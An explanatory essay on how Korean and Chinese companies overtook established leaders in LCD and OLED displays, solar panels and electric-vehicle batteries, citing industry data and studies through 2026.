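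Mathews (2005), in *Strategy and the crystal cycle*, found that no company had ever entered the industry during an upturn. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because by the dates Asakawa quotes, seven of the nine years from 1993 to 2001 fell in a downturn, so a company that ignored the cycle would probably have entered in one anyway. The market for one size of screen could also collapse while another was scarce, which made a slump in the old size a good time to build for the new one. In the spring of 1996, for example, the price of a 10.4-inch screen had fallen to $300, but notebook makers could not get enough 12.1-inch screens and paid $850 or more each.

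Korean companies also had to learn how to run the factories. They bought machines, production recipes and advice from Japanese companies and their suppliers, and started with equipment that other manufacturers already understood. Samsung's second-generation line reached commercial yields in July 1995, at about the time Sharp and DTI were starting up their third-generation lines. Samsung opened its own third-generation line in October 1996, and in 2000 it became the first company to use a sheet of 730 by 920 millimeters. According to Asakawa, American companies, by contrast, always tried to leapfrog rather than begin with an older generation.

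Money was the other requirement. Japanese banks were short of capital after the stock market crash of 1990, so most Japanese manufacturers struggled to pay for new factories. Samsung and LG belonged to large industrial groups with experience in memory chips. When the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s cut off much of their funding, they kept expanding with help from customers and partners. Philips of the Netherlands paid $1.6 billion for half of LG's LCD business, and Dell signed a five-year contract with Samsung worth $8.5 billion.

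By 1999 the two largest producers were Samsung, with 18.8 percent of the world market, and LG's joint venture with Philips, with 16.2 percent. Korea as a whole passed Japan in 2001. Japanese companies had contributed to Korea's rise by selling equipment abroad, and several of them, under pressure from Korea, then taught Taiwanese companies to make LCDs. They worried little about giving away secrets because the technology was a generation old. By Hart's count, Japan's share of production fell from more than 95 percent in 1996 to less than 11 percent in 2005, when Korea and Taiwan each had roughly 40 percent.

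### Plasma and field-emission displays

Companies that expected a technology other than LCDs to replace the tube lost a lot of money. In a plasma display, an electric discharge through gas in tiny cells makes a coating glow. Plasma screens were easier to make in large sizes, so for years it seemed possible that plasma would take over television while LCDs served computers. Hart writes that LCDs became serious competitors in the television market only with the fifth-generation factories. Each later generation made large LCDs cheaper, and plasma could not keep up. Panasonic, which had invested heavily in plasma factories, stopped making the panels in 2013, and Samsung and LG gave up plasma the following year.

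IBM led the market for plasma displays before it became a leader in LCDs. In *Reversing course*, Eggers (2015) used interviews and internal documents to study how IBM made the change. Eggers credits a research organization that combined central and local laboratories, and middle managers who got senior executives to think about the business instead of particular technical problems. This is a single case, but it shows that a company can lead in a technology that fails and still do well in the one that succeeds.

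Field-emission displays were closer to the cathode-ray tube. They replaced its single electron gun with many tiny emitters, each very close to the spot it lit up, so the screen could be flat. Candescent, a Californian company, spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the idea and filed for bankruptcy in 2004. Canon and Toshiba developed a related design and showed prototypes with excellent pictures, but Canon abandoned its plans for a television in 2010. By then, LCD factories had been cutting their costs for nearly twenty years, and a newcomer would have had to match those costs almost at once.

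### China's LCD factories

BOE, now China's largest display maker, began as a manufacturer of vacuum tubes. It entered the LCD business in 2003 by buying the Korean company Hydis. Unions accused BOE of taking the technology and letting Hydis collapse, while BOE blamed the unions, according to SupplyChainBrain, a trade publication. BOE and other Chinese companies then repeated Korea's strategy on a larger scale. In 2018 BOE opened a $6.95 billion generation 10.5 factory in Hefei. Its glass sheets measure about 2.9 by 3.4 meters and hold eight 65-inch television panels, compared with three on the generation 8.5 sheets other manufacturers were using.

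ITIF reports that China's share of world LCD production rose from nothing in 2004 to 72 percent in 2024, while Korea's fell from 36 percent to 4 percent and Taiwan's from 38 percent to 22 percent. China gained this lead in an established technology, since LCDs had been a mass-market product for more than ten years when China started making them.

Government money made constant expansion possible, though estimates of the amount differ. ITIF estimates that BOE received $3.9 billion in subsidies from 2010 to 2021, little more than half the cost of the Hefei factory. Pamir Consulting found that the state paid for 50 to 70 percent of Chinese investment in displays, according to the journalist Stephen Nellis. Display Daily puts the state's share at up to 75 percent of the capital for LCD factories. Much of the difference probably comes from what each estimate includes, since Pamir counts government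 investments, cheap land and cheap loans as well as cash.

With this support, Chinese companies could keep building factories in both good and bad years. The resulting glut lowered prices, and competitors that had to earn a normal return stopped investing. Samsung closed its last LCD line in 2022.

### Did OLED protect Korea?

Korean companies could move from LCDs to OLED (organic light-emitting diode) screens, in which each pixel produces its own light. An OLED screen needs no backlight, can show true black, and can be made thin enough to bend. OLED factories still put transistors on large sheets of glass, as LCD factories do. The difficult new step is to deposit the light-emitting materials precisely, usually by evaporating them through a very fine metal mask, and then seal them against air and moisture. Experience with LCDs therefore gave good manufacturers a head start, but they still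 had a lot to learn.

Samsung began mass-producing small OLED screens in 2007, and LG later specialized in televisions. In 2014 China had about 1 percent of the OLED market. ITIF's *China's OLED Screen Sector Hurting Rivals* (2024) cites Omdia data showing that Samsung and LG still had nearly 90 percent of the market for smartphone OLEDs around 2019. By 2024 they had less than 60 percent, and in the first quarter of that year Chinese companies shipped more OLED panels than Korean ones. ITIF estimated that Chinese displays were at most 18 months behind the leading Korean products.

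Korea has since kept its position better than one would expect from these figures. EconoTimes' *South Korea Retakes OLED Shipment Lead as Revenue Share Reaches 68.3%* (2026) reports data from the Korean industry's own association. In the first half of 2026 Korea shipped 50.1 percent of the world's OLED panels and China 49.8 percent, but Korea received 68.3 percent of the revenue, up from 64.2 percent in 2024. The average Korean panel therefore sold for slightly more than twice as much as the average Chinese one, partly because Korean companies sell more large screens and screens for expensive phones.

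Profits show the same difference. In the first quarter of 2026, Samsung and LG made money on OLED screens for mobile devices, while all five of their Chinese competitors lost money, according to TechNews' *行動 OLED 獲利兩樣情 僅兩大韓廠賺錢中廠全虧* (2026). *As Samsung, BOE expand 8.6G OLED capacity, can LGD keep its edge* (Chiang, 2026) attributes LG Display's first profitable first half in five years to the move from LCD to OLED. That move has protected Korea's income for nearly two decades but has not kept China from catching up in volume. Chinese companies also lost money for years while they were taking over LCDs, so their present losses are weak evidence that they will give up on OLED.

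Japan tried to use the same shift to return to the industry and failed. Sony and Panasonic combined their OLED research in JOLED, a company that planned to print the light-emitting materials with inkjets instead of evaporating them. It filed for bankruptcy protection in 2023. The Chinese company TCL, which had invested in JOLED, is now spending 29.5 billion yuan on a factory that will use inkjet printing.

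Larger glass may also decide the next stage of the contest. OLED makers are moving to generation 8.6, which uses sheets of 2.29 by 2.62 meters, to make screens for laptops and monitors. 권 (2026) reports in *中 OLED 공세 거세진다…삼성은 '8.6세대'·LG는 '공정 혁신' 맞불* that BOE held a ceremony in June 2026 to mark mass production at its 63-billion-yuan plant, and that Samsung started production at its own plant in July. Chinese companies entered LCDs years after the leaders, but they are building this new OLED generation at the same time as the leaders. Wang (2026) reports in *China OLED buildout lifts Korean equipment sales as backlogs grow* that Korean suppliers are selling them some of the machines. Counterpoint Research expects China to pass Korea in total OLED capacity in 2029. Whether it also passes Korea in sales will depend on yields, which are harder to keep high on the larger panels that laptops need.

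## Solar panels: overtaking by scale in the old technology

Chinese solar companies overtook American, Japanese and German ones using crystalline silicon, the technology that the leaders were already using. China now makes about nine in ten of the world's solar cells. Most of the companies that bet on a newer technology in the same years failed.

A solar cell is a thin slice of semiconductor in which light knocks electrons loose and a built-in electric field pushes them towards metal contacts. To make the usual kind, manufacturers purify silicon into polysilicon, crystallize it, saw it into wafers, turn the wafers into cells and seal the cells under glass in a panel, or module. They quote prices per watt of power produced in full sunlight.

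### From Bell Labs to Wuxi

Nemet's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* attributes the fall in cost to a series of contributions by different countries. Bell Labs in the US made the first practical silicon cell in 1954, and the US government paid for much of the early development. When it cut its support in the 1980s, Japanese electronics companies carried on by selling cells for small products, and in 1994 Japan began the first major subsidy program for rooftop panels. Germany's feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for solar electricity introduced in 2000, quadrupled the market. Sharp of Japan was the largest producer of cells until Germany's Q-Cells passed it in 2007.

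China rose much faster, from 14 percent of world cell production in 2006 to 60 percent in 2013, according to *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* by the energy policy researcher David Hart (2020). By 2024 China made 93 percent of the world's polysilicon, 97 percent of the wafers, 90 percent of the cells and 86 percent of the modules, according to *Trends 2025* (2025), from the International Energy Agency's solar program (IEA PVPS). Chinese companies' share is even higher, because they also have factories in Southeast Asia.

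Prices collapsed over the same period. A module cost more than $3.50 per watt in 2007 and about $1.15 in August 2011. In May 2024 the price fell below 10 cents, less than many manufacturers' costs. TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025* reports a price of 9 cents for 2025, slightly higher than the year before.

*Green windows of opportunity* (Lema, Fu and Rabellotti, 2020) argues that governments open most windows of opportunity in clean energy, usually by creating demand. The first window for Chinese solar companies opened in Germany, where subsidized customers wanted more panels than local factories could make. The second opened at home after the financial crisis, when European demand fell and the Chinese government began to pay for installations. Neither window required a new kind of cell. Chinese companies bought machinery on the world market and made the same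 design as everyone else. The paper does describe a green "leapfrog strategy", but the term means that a country can grow without first passing through a highly polluting stage.

The knowledge came largely from Australia. Zhengrong Shi, who founded Suntech in the Chinese city of Wuxi in 2001, had earned a doctorate in solar cells at the University of New South Wales and worked for one of its spin-off companies. *Revisiting the history books* (Green, 2016) describes how the Wuxi government persuaded seven local enterprises to invest $6 million. A colleague who had spent years finding second-hand equipment for the university's laboratories also found it for Suntech, whose first line was producing saleable cells by August 2002. Suntech reported spending $2.5 million on equipment in 2002 and 2003. SolarWorld, a German company that opened its first line a week after Suntech, reported spending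 40 million euros on a line three times as large.

Suntech listed its shares in New York in 2005, and other Chinese solar companies soon followed. By Green's count, the ten leading ones raised $7 billion on American exchanges from 2005 to 2010. Former Suntech staff helped start several of its competitors, including JA Solar, which is still among the world's largest.

### Why Chinese panels were cheaper

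Goodrich, Powell and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the drivers of regional trends in solar photovoltaic manufacturing*, modelled an American and a Chinese factory as of early 2012. Both made the same silicon panel and could buy the same technology. The American factory could produce 500 megawatts of panels a year and the Chinese one 2,000, each a typical size for its country. To give investors an adequate return, the American factory had to charge $1.19 per watt and the Chinese one $0.91, or 23 percent less.

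| Reason for the difference | Effect on the Chinese price per watt |
|---|---|
| Wages, inflation and the return shareholders expect | +1 cent |
| Subsidized land and power, tax breaks, cheap loans | –5 cents |
| Larger factory | –8 cents |
| Cheaper materials from nearby suppliers | –6 cents |
| Cheaper Chinese-made equipment | –9 cents |

(The parts do not add up exactly to the total because of rounding.) Low wages saved the Chinese factory seven cents, but higher inflation and more expensive share capital canceled this out. Goodrich and colleagues attribute 82 percent of the advantage to scale and suppliers and 18 percent to subsidies.

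The 18 percent understates what the state contributed, because building a factory four times as large takes a great deal of capital. The model counts the lower interest on a cheap loan as a subsidy, but it attributes the savings from the larger factory to scale, even if the company needed the loan to build it. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) estimates that subsidies from Chinese cities explain 40 to 50 percent of the overall changes in solar innovation, prices and revenues.

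Green gives the state a smaller role. He points out that American investors paid for most of the early expansion and that the central government gave private solar companies no direct support before 2009. In 2010 Chinese banks offered them credit lines of more than $40 billion, but the companies used little of this. Green works at the university that trained Suntech's founders, so he has an obvious interest in stressing Australia's role. Still, his dates fit a sequence in which foreign capital and German customers started the industry, and Chinese governments kept it growing when both became scarce.

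### Thin film and the price of silicon

A follower that invests heavily in an established technology can lose everything if the technology changes soon afterwards. Around 2008, it looked as if thin-film solar cells might ruin China's new silicon factories in this way. A silicon wafer is nearly 0.2 millimeters thick, while a thin-film cell is a coating of a few thousandths of a millimeter, usually on glass. Thin-film cells need little or no polysilicon, which had become extremely expensive.

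The Congressional Research Service's *Market Dynamics That May Have Contributed to Solyndra's Bankruptcy* (2011) reports that polysilicon rose from about $25 per kilogram in 2003 to about $460 in early 2008, as Germany and Spain subsidized more and more panels. A panel used about 6.5 grams of it per watt, so the cost of this one material was:

- at $460 per kilogram: 0.0065 × 460 = $2.99 per watt
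- at $50 per kilogram: 0.0065 × 50 = $0.33 per watt

A thin-film company that expected to compete against the first figure was in serious trouble against the second. The polysilicon price fell because suppliers had responded to the shortage by building new plants, much as screen makers do in the crystal cycle. It stayed between $50 and $70 from 2009 to 2011. Many silicon panel makers had been buying on long-term contracts below the peak price, so their costs fell by less than the calculation suggests. Module prices still dropped by about two-thirds in four years.

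Few people had expected the shortage to end so soon. In March 2008 the consultancy Lux Research forecast that it would last into 2010, according to Scientific American's *How Solyndra's Failure Promises a Brighter Future for Solar Power*. The Californian company Solyndra, founded in 2005, coated glass tubes with a compound of copper, indium, gallium and selenium. It raised about $1 billion from private investors, and in 2009 the US government guaranteed a loan of $535 million for a new factory. Around that time it sold its modules for $3.24 per watt, and an outside analyst calculated that they cost more than $6 per watt to make. Solyndra filed for bankruptcy in September 2011, when silicon modules sold for less than $1.20 per watt.

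Applied Materials, an American company that had done well selling equipment to display makers, tried to do the same in solar power. Its SunFab was a complete production line that coated glass sheets of 5.7 square meters with amorphous silicon, which has no regular crystal structure. The machines came from its display business, and customers hoped that larger glass would cut the cost of panels as it had cut the cost of screens. But SunFab panels typically turned only 6 to 9 percent of sunlight into electricity, compared with about 14 percent for ordinary silicon panels. To get the same power, a buyer therefore needed at least one and a half times the area, with more glass, mounting and labor. Applied Materials stopped selling the lines in 2010. Suntech, which had bought one, also gave up on thin film that year.

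Betting on a new architecture failed for an incumbent as well as for newcomers. Hart describes how Sharp invested heavily in amorphous silicon while it was still the world's largest solar producer.

First Solar, an American company that uses cadmium telluride, was the main exception. It had brought its manufacturing cost below $1 per watt by the end of 2008, before the steepest fall in panel prices. Its simple production line turned flat glass into finished panels within hours, and the company copied that line from factory to factory. In 2009 it was briefly the world's largest panel maker. It also developed large solar power plants, which gave it a market for its own panels when other buyers turned to cheap silicon.

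Government policy helped First Solar later. American tariffs on Chinese silicon cells, introduced in 2012, did not cover thin film, and since 2023 the company has received large tax credits for manufacturing in the United States. Enerdata's *Global solar PV market trends 2026* reports that First Solar shipped 18 gigawatts of modules in 2025 and was the only non-Chinese company among the top fifteen. This was less than 3 percent of the 643 gigawatts Enerdata counted worldwide. VDMA's *ITRPV 17 Edition* (2026), an industry roadmap, puts crystalline silicon at about 98 percent of the market.

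Even a thin-film company with a real cost advantage would have had to stay ahead of silicon's falling price. Philipps and Warmuth (2026) calculate in *Photovoltaics Report* that panel prices have fallen by about 26.7 percent each time the total number of panels ever made has doubled. Suppose a newcomer's panel would cost 20 percent less than today's silicon panel, but cumulative silicon production doubles while the newcomer builds its factory. If a silicon panel costs 100 today, it will cost 73.3 when the factory opens, while the newcomer's will cost 80, or about 9 percent more.

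Hart thinks this was partly the result of policy. He argues that Chinese subsidies created so much competition that foreign companies could no longer pay for research, which cut off alternatives that might eventually have been cheaper and better than silicon. He may be right about designs that needed a few more years of development. But his argument explains little of Solyndra's failure, because its costs were several dollars a watt too high, and Goodrich and colleagues found that direct subsidies lowered the Chinese price by about five cents a watt.

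### Changes of cell design within China

New designs did change the ranking of companies within the silicon industry. Until the late 2010s, most panels used multicrystalline wafers, which manufacturers cut from blocks of silicon made up of many crystals. These wafers were cheap, but electrons got trapped at the boundaries between the crystals. A monocrystalline wafer comes from a single crystal, which takes longer to grow but loses fewer electrons. China's GCL, the world's largest wafer maker, had invested mainly in multicrystalline wafers, while LONGi, a smaller Chinese company, had specialized in monocrystalline ones.

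LONGi and its suppliers made single crystals cheaper to grow, and LONGi switched early to saws with diamond-coated wire, which cut faster and wasted less silicon. A new design, the passivated emitter and rear cell (PERC), then improved monocrystalline cells more than multicrystalline ones. In the standard cell, aluminum covered the whole back of the wafer, and many electrons were lost where the metal touched the silicon. PERC puts an insulating layer between the two, with small openings for the current. The layer helped monocrystalline cells more because more of their electrons reach the back.

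LONGi overtook GCL in wafers and by 2020 was also the largest module maker. GCL suffered heavy losses and retreated towards its polysilicon business. IEA PVPS reports that nearly all silicon wafers were monocrystalline by 2024.

The inventors of PERC gained much less. Green's group at UNSW published the design in 1989, and he names a Taiwanese company, Sunrise Global, as a pioneer in bringing it to market. The German companies Q-Cells and SolarWorld were also early producers, but Q-Cells became insolvent in 2012 and passed to a Korean owner, and SolarWorld became insolvent in 2017. An early start gave little protection against larger competitors because a manufacturer could convert an existing line to PERC by adding a few machines, which the equipment suppliers sold to anyone.

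The next change, from PERC to TOPCon (tunnel oxide passivated contact), was quicker. PERC's share of cell production fell from about 64 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024, while TOPCon's rose from 30 percent to 70 percent. TOPCon, which the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE developed in the 2010s, keeps the metal off the wafer altogether, with an oxide layer between them thin enough for electrons to cross by quantum tunneling. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* gives efficiencies of 23.5 percent for current TOPCon modules and 21.7 percent for PERC, so a TOPCon module produces about 8 percent more power from the same area.

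JinkoSolar built large TOPCon factories in 2022, earlier than its main rivals. LONGi regarded TOPCon as a stopgap and put more of its effort into other designs, including back-contact cells, which have all their metal on the rear so it doesn't block the light. Jinko overtook LONGi as the largest shipper of modules in 2023, and in 2024 it shipped 92.9 gigawatts, compared with LONGi's 75.8. Jinko was already an established company and had held first place before LONGi did.

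The companies that owned PERC lines had to replace or convert them during a price war. CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* reports that module prices halved in 2023 and fell by another quarter in 2024. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026) notes that much of the world's excess capacity is in older lines that are probably no longer competitive. Aiko, once a leading PERC specialist, moved to back-contact cells, and its module shipments rose by 133 percent in 2025, according to Enerdata. Shipments by Risen, which had backed another alternative called heterojunction, fell by 52 percent.

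Solar companies have also lost the lead without any change of design. Suntech was the world's largest panel maker when prices collapsed in 2011, and its main unit went bankrupt in March 2013 after the company defaulted on its bonds. The price war makes it hard to say how much TOPCon caused the more recent changes in ranking. LONGi was still the second-largest module maker after missing the start of the shift, while GCL lost far more when its main type of wafer disappeared from the market. In both cases, the companies that gained were Chinese.

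### Perovskite tandems

The next candidate, the tandem cell, is a larger technical change. It has a silicon layer topped with a layer of perovskite, one of a family of crystalline materials that manufacturers can deposit as a thin coating. The perovskite captures the blue end of the spectrum efficiently and lets redder light through to the silicon, so the cell wastes less energy as heat. A silicon cell alone cannot get much beyond 29 percent efficiency, even in theory. IEA PVPS reports that tandem cells reached 35 percent in the laboratory in 2025, compared with an average of 25.7 percent for mass-produced TOPCon cells.

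If factories could match the laboratory result, a tandem would produce 36 percent more power than TOPCon from the same area, a much larger gain than TOPCon made over PERC. But researchers usually set such records on cells of about one square centimeter, and it is harder to coat a full-sized wafer evenly. Perovskites also break down under moisture, heat and light, while buyers expect a silicon panel to last 25 years or more. A few years of outdoor tests cannot show whether a tandem will last that long.

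Oxford PV, a British company with a factory in Germany, shipped its first commercial tandem panels in 2024. The next year it licensed its patents for the Chinese market to Trina, one of the largest silicon panel makers. GCL, which lost its lead in the move to monocrystalline wafers, has opened a large perovskite factory. Chinese laboratories also hold many of the efficiency records, so Chinese companies are much closer to the lead in this technology than they were with PERC or TOPCon.

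A tandem still needs a silicon cell underneath, so today's leaders could keep most of their factories and add the perovskite layer at the end. A panel made only of perovskite would threaten them more because it would make their wafer factories unnecessary, but it would lack the tandem's extra efficiency. According to the industry roadmap that TaiyangNews summarizes, silicon-based tandems will exceed 17 percent of the market by 2036, with TOPCon still at about 50 percent. The companies that contribute to that forecast mostly make silicon panels or the equipment for them, and forecasts in 2008 of a long silicon shortage proved wrong within a year.

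## Electric vehicles: from combustion engines to batteries

Chinese carmakers failed for decades to catch up in combustion engines, then overtook most of the world's carmakers in electric cars. This is a clearer case of leapfrogging than anything in displays or solar panels, but it was slow. China began its first large research program on electric cars in 2001, and BYD, which started out making phone batteries, did not end Volkswagen's long lead in the Chinese market until 2024.

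Industry statistics usually count two kinds of car as electric. A battery-electric car has no engine, while a plug-in hybrid has both an engine and a battery that the owner can charge from a socket. An ordinary hybrid, which charges a smaller battery from its own engine and brakes, counts as a conventional car.

### Engines, gearboxes and batteries

A combustion engine burns fuel thousands of times a minute and turns the force into rotation through hundreds of closely fitted metal parts. It runs well only in a limited range of speeds, so the car also needs a gearbox. The leading carmakers, and suppliers such as Germany's Bosch, had spent a century making engines and gearboxes cleaner, quieter and more durable. Much of what they knew was in test records and their engineers' experience, which a newcomer could not easily buy. Whitfield and Wuttke (2024) note that eight of the ten largest carmakers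 by revenue in 2023 were still headquartered in North America, Western Europe or Japan. Korea had caught up in conventional cars, but Taiwan and other latecomers had failed.

China's government had supported carmaking since the 1950s and declared it a "pillar industry" in 1994. Foreign carmakers that wanted to produce in China had to form joint ventures and could own no more than half of them. The government hoped the Chinese partners would learn from the foreign ones. But *China's leapfrogging in electromobility* (Altenburg, Corrocher and Malerba, 2022) reports that foreign companies kept their best technology out of the ventures for fear of losing it. The Chinese partners, mostly state-owned, made good money selling foreign brands and had little reason to develop their own.

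An electric motor has very few moving parts and pulls strongly from a standstill, so most electric cars need only one gear. They have no pistons, crankshaft, exhaust system or fuel tank, so companies that specialized in those parts lost much of their advantage. The battery is now the difficult component. Chinese companies already made lithium batteries for phones and computers, so they started with a skill that most carmakers lacked.

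Much of the car stayed the same. The International Energy Agency's *What Next for the Global Car Industry* (2025) estimates that more than two-thirds of the market for car parts is unrelated to what drives the wheels, and only about 20 percent is specific to combustion engines. A carmaker can refit an engine-car factory for electric cars within a year. Established carmakers therefore kept most of their equipment and suppliers, along with their brands and dealers. But they lost their advantage in engines, which had been the main barrier to newcomers. The European Union still makes over 90 percent of the engines and related parts for its combustion cars, but just over 40 percent of the batteries and related parts for its battery-electric ones.

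### China's policy from 2001 to 2026

| Date | Policy |
|---|---|
| 2001 | National research program on battery-electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles |
| 2008–2009 | Trials in 13 cities, later 25; first subsidies for buyers |
| 2014 | Exemption from the 10 percent tax on buying a car |
| 2015–2019 | List of approved battery makers, all of them Chinese |
| 2016 | Purchase subsidies of up to $8,000 per car begin to fall |
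| 2018 | Quotas for carmakers; foreign companies may own electric-car factories outright |
| 2022 | National purchase subsidies end |
| 2026 | Full exemption from purchase tax ends |

Wan Gang, an engineer who had worked for Audi in Germany, led the 2001 research program and became China's science minister in 2007. Altenburg and colleagues say the government wanted to reduce urban air pollution and saw a chance to get ahead of foreign carmakers. Zhu (2021), in *A Tale of Two E-Mobilities*, puts more weight on reducing China's dependence on imported energy.

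Purchase subsidies came to 4.5 billion euros between 2009 and 2015. Several large cities also gave electric car buyers free license plates, at little cost to the cities, while buyers of combustion cars had to enter a lottery or an auction for theirs. Cities also bought electric buses and taxis, so manufacturers had customers before many private drivers were interested.

The battery list protected Chinese suppliers from the Korean companies that then led the technology. Samsung and LG had opened battery factories in China, but carmakers that used their batteries could not get the subsidies. CATL, a Chinese battery company founded in 2011, became the world's largest in 2017.

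Quotas then moved part of the cost from the government to the carmakers. Under the first version of the rules, a battery-electric car earned 0.8 credits plus 0.012 for each kilometer of range, up to a limit. A car with a range of about 270 kilometers earned four. For 2019, a company needed credits equal to 10 percent of the conventional cars it made or imported, so a company with a million conventional cars needed 100,000 credits, which 25,000 of these electric cars would earn. A company that fell short had to buy credits from one with a surplus, so slower carmakers paid electric specialists such as BYD and Tesla.

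China's electric-car sales barely grew after the government halved subsidies, rising from 1.08 million in 2018 to 1.16 million in 2020, and Europe overtook China as the largest market. The Chinese market seemed at the time to depend on subsidies, but growth then resumed. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) puts the electric share of new cars sold in China in 2025 at almost 55 percent, up from 5.7 percent in 2020.

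### Lithium iron phosphate

In a lithium-ion battery, lithium ions move between two electrodes as the battery charges and discharges. Japanese and Korean manufacturers mostly made the positive electrode from compounds of nickel and cobalt, which store a lot of energy but are expensive. Chinese companies put more effort into lithium iron phosphate (LFP). It is cheaper, lasts longer and is less likely to catch fire, but it stores less energy, so for years it seemed better suited to buses than to cars.

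Like LCDs, LFP batteries were an American invention. A group at the University of Texas identified LFP as a battery material in the 1990s, and A123 Systems, a Massachusetts company, built factories to make LFP batteries for cars. A123 went bankrupt in 2012, when few people were buying electric cars, and a Chinese parts company bought it.

Chinese manufacturers made up for some of LFP's weakness by changing the way they packed it. In an ordinary battery pack, cells sit inside modules, and the frames and wiring take up much of the space. BYD's Blade battery, introduced in 2020, has long, flat cells that go straight into the pack. Suppose that an LFP cell stores 400 watt-hours per liter and a nickel cell 600, and that cells fill 40 percent of an ordinary pack and 60 percent of the new one:

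- nickel cells, ordinary pack: 600 × 0.4 = 240 watt-hours per liter
- LFP cells, ordinary pack: 400 × 0.4 = 160
- LFP cells, new pack: 400 × 0.6 = 240

The cell figures are invented, but BYD claimed a similar improvement in its use of space. Nickel cells benefit less from tight packing because they need more protection against fire.

Producing more batteries also made them cheaper. According to the IEA, China and the United States had made similar total quantities of electric-car batteries before 2018 and charged similar prices. By 2024 China had made more than six times as many as the United States, and its packs cost over 20 percent less. A cell made entirely in Europe would cost 70 percent more than a Chinese one, and about half the difference comes from manufacturing efficiency and automation. Northvolt, the Swedish company that European carmakers had hoped would close the gap, went bankrupt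 in 2025.

### How far China has overtaken

Altenburg and colleagues asked whether China was still catching up or had already moved ahead. They counted patents on electric vehicles and found that China's share of inventions rose from an average of 4.4 percent in 1991–2000 to 33.3 percent in 2011–2014. In 2006, BYD became the first Chinese company among the top 20 applicants. Ten years later, half of the top 20 were Chinese.

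Chinese patents were of lower quality. From 2001 to 2014, the average Chinese invention had 1.3 patents, compared with 3.1 worldwide, so most Chinese applicants sought protection only at home. Altenburg and colleagues think quality was improving, partly because newer Chinese patents were cited more. The citation evidence is hard to check because their paper prints the same yearly figures for citations received and citations made.

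They therefore also looked at sales, and reached a different conclusion for each product. China had clearly leapfrogged in electric buses. It had 98 percent of the world's 513,000 electric buses in 2019, and BYD, including a joint venture, had 29 percent of the European market. They describe China as leapfrogging in batteries in the paper's abstract, but as level with Japan and Korea in its conclusion. In passenger cars, China was still catching up. Its carmakers sold almost entirely to a protected home market, and one estimate from 2019 put exports at only about 2,500 electric cars.

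Chinese companies have since shown that they can sell electric cars abroad. China exported more than 2.5 million electric cars in 2025, twice as many as the year before, according to IEA data. Chinese companies made four-fifths of these exports, up from less than two-fifths in 2021, when Tesla and other foreign companies made most of them. China produced 16 million of the world's nearly 22 million electric cars that year and over 80 percent of battery cells. Including cars made in factories abroad, Chinese carmakers supplied 60 percent of the electric cars sold worldwide, and European and North American carmakers supplied about 15 percent each, according to the IEA's *Close to 30% of cars sold this year* (2026).

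China's electric car exports more than doubled again in the first half of 2026. But the IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that over a million electric cars exported from China in the previous 18 months had not been registered as sales elsewhere. Chinese factories could make about twice as many electric cars as they produced in 2024, and the resulting price war has pushed companies to look for buyers abroad.

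The move to batteries explains only part of China's success. The IEA found that a small SUV costs over 30 percent less to make in China than in advanced economies, whether it runs on a battery or an engine. Nearly two-thirds of the cars China exported in 2025 were conventional. China might therefore have become a major car exporter even without electric cars, through the kind of low-cost manufacturing that won it the solar industry. But Chinese brands would have found it much harder to take over their home market, because foreign companies had dominated it for decades with conventional cars.

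Volkswagen had nearly 20 percent of the Chinese car market in 2019, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. Dealerfloor's *Volkswagen loses ground in China as Geely surges ahead* puts its share at 12.2 percent in 2024 and 10.9 percent in 2025. German, Japanese and American brands together had about a third of the market in the first eleven months of 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Major foreign carmakers set to stage a comeback in China this year* (2026).

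When tax breaks and subsidies for electric cars shrank at the start of 2026, Volkswagen returned to first place in China for two months and BYD fell to fourth (Autocar Professional, *BYD Falls to Fourth and Volkswagen Reclaims Top Spot in China Sales*). But by June, foreign and joint-venture brands had only 24.5 percent of the market (Yicai Global, *Foreign, JV Automakers' China Market Share Falls Below 25% for First Time*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported record falls in German carmakers' Chinese sales in the second quarter, although the whole market was shrinking too.

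### Tesla and the Chinese newcomers

Tesla, founded in California in 2003, was the first company to use the new technology on a large scale. It had no combustion-engine business to protect. It put thousands of laptop-style battery cells into a sports car in 2008 and followed it with a large sedan in 2012. At the end of 2019 it began production in Shanghai, in a factory it owned outright, and its cars were soon among the best-selling electric models in China. The shift to batteries helped newcomers in both the United States and China, and Chinese companies gained more because far more of them entered.

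BYD passed Tesla in yearly battery-electric sales in 2025, selling about 2.26 million cars against Tesla's 1.63 million, according to Xinhua's *BYD overtakes Tesla in 2025 EV sales* (2026). Tesla led again in the first quarter of 2026. BYD retook the lead in the second quarter, delivering 557,090 battery-electric cars against Tesla's 480,126, according to *BYD sold more EVs globally than Tesla in Q2 2026* (Paul Tan's Automotive News, 2026).

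BYD is much larger than this comparison suggests because it also sells plug-in hybrids. 周 (2026), in *比亚迪重回月销50万辆！海外大涨、纯电领跑*, reports that BYD was the world's fourth-largest carmaker of any kind in the third quarter of 2026, up from seventh a year earlier. Hybrids made up almost 60 percent of its passenger-car sales at one point in 2024, so BYD did not skip combustion engines altogether. It bought a small state-owned carmaker in 2003 and made conventional cars, often close copies of Japanese models, until 2022.

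Many other newcomers failed. Altenburg and colleagues mention Zotye as a challenger to the established carmakers and Byton as a start-up that hired managers from those carmakers. Zotye had largely stopped making cars by 2020, and Byton ran out of money before putting a car on sale. WM Motor, once among the best-funded Chinese start-ups, filed for bankruptcy in 2023. China succeeded despite these failures because so many of its companies were trying. A single follower making the same bet would have faced much worse odds than the country's success suggests.

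### Toyota's hybrids and hydrogen

Toyota also expected cars to change but chose different technologies. Its Prius, launched in 1997, was the first mass-produced hybrid. Its electric motor helps when the engine is least efficient, and braking recharges the battery. Hybrids drew on Toyota's skill in engines and needed no charging stations, so the company could sell them almost anywhere.

Hydrogen was a riskier bet. Toyota's Mirai, launched in 2014, makes electricity by combining hydrogen with oxygen in a fuel cell. It refuels in minutes, but hardly any country has built many hydrogen stations. Toyota sold fewer than 30,000 in the first ten years. Making hydrogen with electricity and turning it back into electricity in the car also wastes more than half the energy. Meanwhile, battery cars kept getting cheaper and gaining range.

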